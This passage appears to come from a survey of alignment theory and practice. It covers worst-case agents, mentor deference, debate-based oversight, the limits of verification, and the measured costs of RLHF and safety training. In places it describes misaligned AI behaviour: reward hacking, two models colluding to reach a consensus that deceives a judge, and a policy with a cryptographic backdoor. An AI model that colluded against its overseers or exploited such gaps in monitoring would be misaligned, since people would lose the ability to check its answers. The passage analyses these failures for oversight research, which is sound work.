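An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this reversal by keeping account of the branch that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that it represents each possibility by a probability distribution μ with a weight λ, plus an offset b, and values a result f at

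λ × (average of f under μ) + b.

When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's value to the offset b. In an urn with no black balls, for example, the agent had a 60 in 90 chance of winning on yellow, and that value stays in b after yellow is ruled out. Betting on black is therefore still worth 60/90 in every possible urn, while betting on red is still worth 30/90 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan.

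### What the regret bounds promise

An agent that always took the sure 4 would never learn whether the gamble was better. Kosoy's theory of *robust bandits* addresses this problem (a bandit is a problem of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs). The agent has several hypotheses, each of which gives only a range of possible outcomes for an option. It assumes the worst within each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it tries whichever option might offer the best guarantee.

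Suppose the gamble's chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.9 in every round under one hypothesis, and between 0.5 and 0.9 under another. The best guarantee is the sure 4 under the first hypothesis and the gamble, at 5 a round, under the second. The agent tries the gamble because it may be worth a guaranteed 5. If it wins well under half the time over a long stretch, it rejects the second hypothesis and takes the sure 4 from then on. If the first hypothesis is true but the chance happens to stay at 0.6, the agent may never find out which hypothesis is right, but this doesn't matter because it earns an average of 6 a round.

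*Regret* measures how well this works. Let V* be the best guaranteed reward per round under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is

T × V* − expected total reward.

Kosoy (2024) proved in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that, for a large class of such problems, an agent can keep its total regret over T rounds proportional to √T. Its average regret per round therefore falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved regret bounds for a wider class of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, including reinforcement learning in environments small enough to list every state in a table.

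Low regret means that the agent gets what its partial knowledge could have guaranteed, which may be much less than it could have earned. For example, if the first hypothesis is true and the gamble wins 90% of the time, an agent that always takes the sure 4 has no regret, although it gives up 5 points a round.

### A small agent that works this way

Aryal and colleagues built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with ordinary Bayesian ones. The agents chose repeatedly between two options that gave 1 point with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 option sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent started with an estimate.

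| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world. Caution helped when the Bayesian agent's estimate was badly wrong and made no difference when it was right. In mostly safe worlds, caution increased regret. The worse option loses 0.4 points each time, and the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose it 99 times, losing about 40 points, while the Bayesian agent typically chose it once. The Bayesian agent also lost 1,000 points to a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, but this averages only about 15 points a run. The infra-Bayesian agent is therefore better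 in those worlds only if a catastrophe is worse than a 1,000-point loss.

The same agent handled a world containing a predictor of its choices. In a version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 1 point, and a closed box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent one. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the complete rules, including the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

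### Asking before doing something new

In these bandit problems, an agent can recover from a bad round because the next one offers the same choices, but a robot that has flooded a house can't start again. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), trial and error works only on the assumption that every mistake can be repaired. An agent that can't make that assumption can sometimes ask for help from someone who knows more.

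*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent designed to act safely on an incomplete world model. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, and β is 0.95. The agent keeps the first three. If a new policy is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in those models and a familiar one is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the agent prefers the familiar policy because its worst result is 0.4 rather than 0.1.

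The agent can also defer to a *mentor*, such as a person, who then chooses its next action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if that estimate exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8 against the agent's 0.4, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers about one time in five. If every plan has a pessimistic value of zero, it always defers.

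Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to recognise, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is how probable a twin of that model is relative to it. The twin matches the true world until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Past data can't rule the twin out, as with the twins in Cohen's later work on imitation, but this one gives the agent a reason to hold back rather than an excuse to pursue reward. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent takes seriously, so any plan that causes E has a pessimistic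 value of zero.

The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β must be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1 to give a 99% guarantee. If the agent first watches the mentor for long enough to raise the true model's probability to a half, β need only be within 5 × 10⁻⁶ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a mentored period for this reason.

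The theorem covers good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. If curing a disease is an unprecedented event of the kind the theorem covers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it unless the mentor does it first. Like a quantilizer, the agent is better suited to familiar tasks than new ones, and at familiar tasks it can still improve on the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

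This agent also needs realizability, meaning that its guarantee holds only if one of its models is true, though the agent need not know which. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption innocuous because the list of models can include every computable world. But including them all makes the agent impossible to run and much larger than any world it could be part of.

### An AI that only answers questions

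Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose separating understanding the world from acting in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a *Scientist AI* that has no goals in the world. Its world model generates theories that might explain the data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the ones that are simpler and fit the data better. The averaging is meant to keep the system from being more confident than its evidence allows when several theories fit.

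People could use such a system as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent, blocking any proposed action that the system estimates is too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show why the average estimate across theories may be the wrong one, and look for a cautious but plausible theory instead. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of harm under each is 1%, 20% and 90%. The average, weighted by probability, is 15.6%. A cautious guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by its chance of harm, which gives 0.006, 0.06 and 0.09, and adopts the theory with the largest product, so it assumes a 90% chance of harm.

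If the true theory is at least as probable as any other, the adopted theory's chance of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. This is because the adopted theory is no more probable, yet its probability multiplied by its chance of harm is at least as large. With enough data of the right kind, the true theory becomes the most probable, provided it was among the theories considered. Scientist AI therefore reduces overconfidence among known theories, but this guarantee doesn't cover a danger that none of them includes.

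A system that only answers questions is safer in one respect, because it can't flood a house while it learns. But people or other systems will act on its answers, and their actions will change the world it describes. *AI and World Models* (2026) reports that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and the inference engine, and still treats the technical feasibility of the whole approach as an open question.

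### Timidity and computation

The most common objection to worst-case reasoning is that it makes an agent too timid. If the set of possible worlds is wide enough, it contains one in which any action ends badly, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The replies to this objection all narrow the set: β excludes the least likely worlds, a mentor shows which actions are safe, and evidence rules out some hypotheses. Each is sensible but removes some protection, because an unlikely world, such as the fourth model in the example above at 4%, may be the true one.

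The other objection concerns computation. Kosoy and Pathak found a learner for one class of robust bandits, in which the options and the outcomes each form a ball and linear equations connect them. The learner's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds, T. (They credit GPT-6 Astra with improving the learner's regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T.) Several small changes, such as giving the set of outcomes flat sides and corners, make the problem *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. In most of the hard variants, the agent can't efficiently find the best option even if it knows the true hypothesis.

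NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and real problems may be easier. Demski and Garrabrant add that a theory can explain something about practical systems even if nobody could run it. They also warn that an idealisation may become too unlike the thing it describes, and give the example of AIXI, which is not part of the environment it reasons about. Cohen and Hutter expect better approximations to Bayesian reasoning to make pessimistic agents more practical too.

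Much depends on those approximations, because nearly all the favourable results are theorems about idealised agents. Aryal and colleagues' agent runs, but it is a small program with a short list of hypotheses written by hand. Of the work described here, only Xu and colleagues' experiments used large trained models, and they tested beliefs supplied in a prompt, not whether a neural network can learn a set of hypotheses broad enough to be safe. An approximation may also lose the property that makes the idealised agent safe. The pessimistic agent is safe because it never discards a twin world, even one with a probability of one in a billion, but a practical system that compares five or ten trained models will probably not include that twin.

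## How much computation and human judgement alignment needs in principle

Checking a system can take far more computation than running it. Some researchers use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need, to argue that nobody will ever be able to confirm that a powerful AI system is aligned. Others use the same theory to show that a person with very little time could supervise enormous computations by judging a debate between two AI systems.

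### What no checker can do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect safety checker is therefore impossible. Suppose a robot's controller runs some program P and smashes a vase if P ever stops. The controller is safe exactly when P runs forever, so a checker that was right about every controller could also tell whether any program stops. Problems that no program can solve in every case are called *undecidable*.

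Similar arguments apply to nearly any property of what a program does. Großmann cites two that concern AI. Agarwal (2026) showed that non-trivial alignment properties are undecidable for systems able to run any program, and Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) showed that a monitor watching such a system run can't always decide whether an action will cause harm.

A neural network that answers in a fixed number of steps always stops, so a checker can in principle examine it completely, but the time required is an obstacle. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Once a checker has identified which units are passing signals, the remaining algebra is easy, but 30 units allow about a billion on-off patterns and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Großmann reports that verifying even simple properties of these networks is *NP-complete*, so every known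 method takes exponential time on some of them.

These are worst-case results, so a checker that fails on some networks may still succeed on the one a developer wants to use. Similarly, quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, can take about n² steps on some lists of n items, but programmers use it widely because it's usually much faster.

Developers can also choose a system that is easy to check, as Omohundro argued. If an engineer can't analyse a robot's controller, she can put a small circuit between it and the motors to limit their speed to one metre a second. She can then prove that the limit holds by analysing only the circuit, whatever the controller computes and whether or not P stops. Großmann accepts that restricted systems may be easy to verify.

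This reply is weaker when applied to conversation. Ball and colleagues (2026), whom Großmann also cites, constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Developers also choose less than the reply implies, because they pick a network's architecture and how it is trained, but training determines what it computes. If they insist on a system they can check, they may have to give up some capability.

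### "The Alignment Trap"

In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to have five independent proofs that machine learning can't produce AI that is both safe and highly capable. The soundest concerns verification. Yao builds a policy from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The policy acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of its variables. Checking this is *coNP-complete*. One combination that makes the formula false quickly proves that the policy is unsafe, but no known method can always quickly prove that no such combination exists.

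A policy that isn't perfectly safe fails on at least one of the 2^m inputs, so the proof covers only error tolerances below 2^−m. Yao says that high-stakes uses require an error rate of at most one in a billion. The proof covers that tolerance only when m is less than 30, although Yao says that it falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. With m = 20, there are only about a million inputs, and a computer can test them all. When m is 30 or more, the proof no longer applies to that tolerance, and random testing can give a good estimate of the error rate. If three billion random inputs produce no failure, the error rate is below one in a billion with 95% confidence. At a thousand tests a second, this takes about 35 days.

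Random tests reveal little about inputs unlike those in the sample. Yao answers the worst-case objection by arguing that a capable AI system will search for edge cases, which turns every deployment into a worst case. That is a good reason to worry about rare inputs, but the coNP result concerns the worst *system* someone might have to check. A system that looks for loopholes needn't be built around a complicated formula. An attacker could deliberately build one that is, however, and Yao describes a policy with a cryptographic backdoor, which is a real problem for anyone vetting a system from an untrusted supplier.

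Several of the other proofs have more serious faults. One is meant to show that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings. Yao defines a safety margin and notes that it changes continuously with the parameters. But if safety requires a margin of 0.1, a network with a margin of 0.2 stays safe under any small enough change to its parameters. It is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, and the safe settings have some volume. Yao asserts the opposite in the next step. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, but a set with zero volume should have produced none.

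A related theorem states that training will almost never reach a safe policy. It assumes as an axiom that the set of safe policies is too thin for a training path to hit.

Another proof miscounts functions. Yao defines expressiveness as the ability to fit any yes-or-no pattern on m inputs. There are 2^m such patterns, but the proof counts 2^(2^m), which is the number for inputs that are m *bits* long. For m = 10, a single safe function is one in 1,024 under the definition, but about one in 10³⁰⁸ under the proof's count. Even the larger count would prove little, because functions that multiply correctly are just as rare among all functions and pocket calculators can compute them.

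The claim about rare disasters is better supported. A system that learns only from real events needs more than a million independent samples to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster. Developers can reduce the number of real samples needed by using simulations or near misses, provided they know what to simulate. Yao's options also include limiting a system's capability to a level where verification is feasible, which is essentially the designer's reply.

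### Reaching agreement on many objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how much people and AI systems would have to tell one another. The analysis first appeared as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), and the current version is Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. It builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing.

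There are N parties, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective gives each of D possible states a score from 0 to 1. The parties begin with different priors and private information, and they update their beliefs as they exchange messages. They agree when, for every objective, any two parties' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

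Proposition 1 states that for some objectives and priors, any method of reaching agreement requires at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the bound counts communication. Proposition 3 covers a narrower class of conversations, in which the parties first work out a shared prior in a standard way and each bit shifts the likelihoods by at most a constant factor. If ν measures how far apart their priors are to begin with, the bound rises to

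M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits.

Neither formula fixes the constant in front. With that constant set to 1, logarithms to base 2, three parties, ε = 1/16 and ν = 1/2, the bounds are:

| Objectives (M) | States (D) | Proposition 1 | Proposition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 180 bits | 360 bits |
| 1,000 | 8 | 36,000 bits | 72,000 bits |
| 5 | about a billion | 180 bits | 24 billion bits |
| 1 | about a billion | 36 bits | 4.8 billion bits |
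| about a billion | about a billion | 39 billion bits | 5 × 10¹⁸ bits |

The earlier room with thirty objects has roughly a billion states. At one bit a second, a person would need three minutes to supply 180 bits and about 765 years to supply 24 billion.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of objectives. One candidate is corrigibility, roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's reasoning, given in a June 2026 talk, is that developers should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for ideally rational, cooperative agents. *Position*, a paper on the complexity of RLHF, makes the related claim that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse values closely, resist attacks and changed conditions, and keep its resource needs polynomial.

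The advice is sensible, but the table supports only part of it. Under Proposition 1, a thousand objectives require 36,000 bits, less than five kilobytes. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if there are nearly as many separate objectives as states of the world. The bound also grows in proportion to M, so in the hard cases settling one objective saves no work on the next. Human values probably overlap much more than that, which is also a reason to doubt the independence assumption in Marklund and colleagues' bound. Under Proposition 3, the total depends mostly on the number of states, and going from five objectives to one still leaves 4.8 billion bits. Nayebi therefore also recommends concentrating on the states that matter most for safety.

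Agreement is always possible eventually. Nayebi gives a method that needs at most on the order of M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²) messages. For the first row of the table, with δ = 0.1 and the same treatment of constants, this is about seven billion messages, compared with a lower bound of a few hundred bits. Nayebi calls the bounds closely matched "up to polynomial terms", but in small cases those terms account for nearly all of the upper bound.

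Agents with limited computation do much worse in this analysis. For two such agents with a shared prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi calculates a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long. This is an upper limit for one particular method, so a better method might need far fewer steps. Separately, agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling need at least about 1/ν samples to deal with a difference of size ν. In the hardest case, ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, and 30 states require about 10¹³ samples.

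Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits errors in its reward, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. Samples will probably miss some rare, harmful states, but whether a system exploits them depends on how hard it searches, which quantilizers and similar methods limit.

### How a debate saves the judge's time

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through *debate*. Two systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and her verdict becomes the reward.

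Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win in a board game within 20 moves, with ten options at each move. There are 10²⁰ possible games, so she can't examine them all. Debate could help, with one debater playing White and the other Black. If both play perfectly, White wins within 20 moves exactly when White can force such a win, so the judge only needs to watch one game. With perfect debaters, a judge with polynomial time can decide any problem in *PSPACE* this way. *PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

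Debate can also break up a long calculation. Suppose a ledger lists eight payments, 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 3, 8 and 6, which total 44. Alice claims that they total 50, and the judge has time to look up only one payment. Alice has to split her claim, so she says that the first four total 22 and the last four total 28. Bob disputes the 28. Alice then says that the fifth and sixth total 8 and the last two total 20, and Bob disputes the 20. Finally, she says that the seventh is 8 and the eighth is 12. Bob disputes the 12, and the judge looks up the eighth payment, sees that it is 6 and rules for Bob.

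The judge also checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the total in dispute, so if that total is false, at least one of the two numbers is false and Bob can pick it. If Alice had claimed 44, she could have told the truth at every step. Each round halves the part of the ledger in dispute, so with a million payments the debate would take 20 rounds and the judge would still look up only one payment.

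Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much a judge has to read. In their version of debate, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the computation consists of s simple logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The judge needs log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob means, one for its output and two for its inputs. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. They also prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

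The judge has to be right about the few bits she reads. If she is wrong about one step in a thousand, a correct computation with a million steps contains about a thousand at which she would wrongly side with Bob, and he only has to find one. Nayebi similarly notes that debate depends critically on a correct and unbiased judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) and other theoretical work represent human judgement as an *oracle*, which returns a definite answer to each question. Results of this kind show how seldom a protocol has to consult a person, but not how reliable her answers are.

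### Flaws that nobody can find

The original theory assumes debaters have unlimited computation. Real debaters may know that an argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. If Bob must choose one to dispute, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

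An earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computation can then always win. But the written argument can be very long. An AI system that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and many questions have no complete argument short enough to write down.

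*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the shorter, branching format but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example with 100 subclaims, Bob can give each a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reliably identify a probability that is wrong. If her conclusion needs all 100 subclaims and they are treated as independent, it has only a 37% chance of being true under Bob's probabilities, and her argument fails.

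The same tactic can defeat a true argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, Bob can still give each a probability of 99%, and Alice gains little by showing that one of them should have been 100%. The protocol therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence is stable, because lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% hardly affects the conclusion. For software, Alice should therefore supply many overlapping tests instead of one long chain of reasoning.

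| Protocol | Debaters' computation | What the argument must be like | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Divisible into parts that a person can judge | An honest debater with limited computation may not find the flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Limited | Written out in full | Covers fewer problems and needs long arguments |
| Prover-estimator debate | Bob needs not much more than Alice | Stable and divisible into solvable parts | Rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments |

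Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the system less useful but not less safe. The theorem covers questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check.

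The authors count a protocol as successful if training with it leads to correct answers on almost all questions drawn from some distribution. This standard suits ordinary supervision better than it suits a system for which one wrong answer could be a catastrophe. The proof also calls for some caution, because an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and corrected it.

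### Experiments with weaker judges

Real judges make mistakes and real debaters miss good arguments, so experiments are needed to measure how much of debate's theoretical advantage remains in practice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge to assess. The researchers recorded what each judge believed beforehand, so that they wouldn't credit debate with knowledge the judge already had.

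| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Humans, on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, in one setting | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in the same setting | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

People's accuracy improved by about 16 percentage points, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The researchers say the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but a p-value of 1.0 doesn't support that. The models' accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The models started at about 85% accuracy, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate how well each kind of judge uses an argument.

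*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a use closer to the original proposal, in which a weaker model acts as the judge and labels a stronger model's answers for training. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer and with *consultancy*, where the judge hears from a single adviser. The paper also describes earlier research on four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system, debate succeeded most often. But every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger, whereas the theorems for perfect debaters predict no such decline.

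The weakest judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreements step by step towards a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the score by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The researchers suggest that weak judges find it easier to check a consensus than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and judges' ability made no significant difference with the other pair. Collaboration also gives up the safeguard that the theory of debate depends on, because two systems with a shared interest in misleading the judge could reach a consensus and neither would have a reason to expose the deception.

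## What alignment has cost in practice

Developers were devoting resources to alignment long before anyone proved these bounds, and a few have published figures. The burdens include computation, data, human labour and lost capability. It helps to consider them separately, because a method can impose almost none of one and a prohibitive amount of another.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying RLHF to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the largest InstructGPT on human demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, so alignment added about 65, or 1.8%. Those figures leave out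 data collection and experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the total cost with these included was a fraction of GPT-3's.

About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for 33,000. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. Only one contractor usually judged each comparison because this saved money, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

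The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was then more cost-effective than training bigger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

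The model got worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, which the researchers called an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in more training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from. The model then did better than GPT-3 on one common-sense test but still did worse on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. The size of the tax matters for safety because developers may not adopt a technique that makes their product much worse.

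OpenAI's alignment training for InstructGPT, which used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, mostly made the model obedient. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm, and when a user asked it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, cut the data much further. They took a language model with 65 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 prompts paired with replies, without reinforcement learning or human comparisons. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges found LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

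In smaller experiments, making the prompts more varied and the replies better improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind didn't. The saving in data therefore depended partly on human labour. Zhou and colleagues describe writing varied prompts and good replies in a uniform style as laborious.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explained its result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, according to which a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. The hypothesis is the practical version of the hope that a capable system already knows what the specification leaves out.

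*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make this precise by measuring how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. Adapting a pretrained model can take as little as a few kilobytes, about a hundredth of the 0.3 megabytes in the earlier worked example on outcome-based objectives. The two figures are compatible because the few kilobytes are added to everything the model has already learned, and they cover ordinary tasks, not safety under extreme optimisation. The paper also reports that models reached the same performance with much shorter programs after post-training (everything after pretraining, including alignment), so post-training makes a real difference even when the model already had the ability.

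The evidence against the hypothesis comes mainly from reasoning tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples from a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The task-specific models did far better on those tasks. If a model only had to learn a style of reply, the choice of examples shouldn't have mattered so much. Defenders answer that the critics assume a model that "has" an ability should reach its best performance after very little training, and that the original hypothesis was too loosely defined to imply this.

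The type of training also doesn't determine whether a model gains a new capability or draws on one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

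The hypothesis seems to hold fairly well for tone and format, but rather less well for difficult skills. Refusing harmful requests falls in between. LIMA's training set had only 13 examples of such refusals, and the model replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. But it replied safely to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Good behaviour learned from a few examples may also be easy to remove, since training on a small dataset can undo it.

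### Capability lost in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when developers add safety training after reasoning training. They used the model s1.1-32B and two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. Each refusal follows a short fixed thought in one set and long reasoning in the other. Accuracy is the average over three tests in mathematics and science, and the last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

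| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The safety training took very little computation. On eight H200 graphics processors, it ran for 10 minutes with the short refusals and 15 minutes with the reasoned ones, or at most two processor-hours. But the short refusals lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. The trade-off was even worse for a model named LIMO32B. Training it on the reasoned refusals lowered its score on a science test by 8 points, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

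Later results make the trade-off look more like a problem with the data, though Huang and colleagues thought it seemed unavoidable for models trained in this order. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that safety examples written by a different model pull the trained model away from its own way of reasoning. They asked the model to rephrase each example in its own words, discarded failed attempts, and trained it on the rest. In a 7-billion-parameter relative of s1.1-32B, training on the original short refusals cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased ones cut it only to 48.7%. The share of safe replies was 96.3% with the rephrased examples, compared with 99.5% with the originals.

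Rephrasing recovered only 3 points on another of the three datasets, so it isn't a complete explanation. Ten examples were also enough to get the model to refuse effectively, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. Much of the damage in these experiments may have come from using a thousand examples when far fewer would have been enough.

Other remedies change the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) restricts weight updates to a simple form that takes only a few numbers per row and column to describe, and reports similar safety with reasoning close to the original. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning where training on fixed examples had harmed reasoning. Developers can therefore avoid losing capability by using more computation, since reinforcement learning has to generate new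 replies throughout training, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) notes is computationally demanding.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to eliminate the tax on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They define it as

safety tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after)),

where J is the model's average score on a set of harmless reasoning tasks. Each training step has a direction that improves safety and a direction that improves reasoning. When the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety step that would damage reasoning. With only two parameters, suppose the safety direction is (3, −1) and the reasoning direction is (0, 2). The −1 works against reasoning, so the method changes the safety step to (3, 0), which keeps most of it.

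This is guaranteed to prevent loss only for very small steps, and only on the kinds of task that J includes. If J includes mathematics but not French, for example, a model could still lose its French. The method also needs a powerful language model to grade several replies to each safety prompt, which adds computation.

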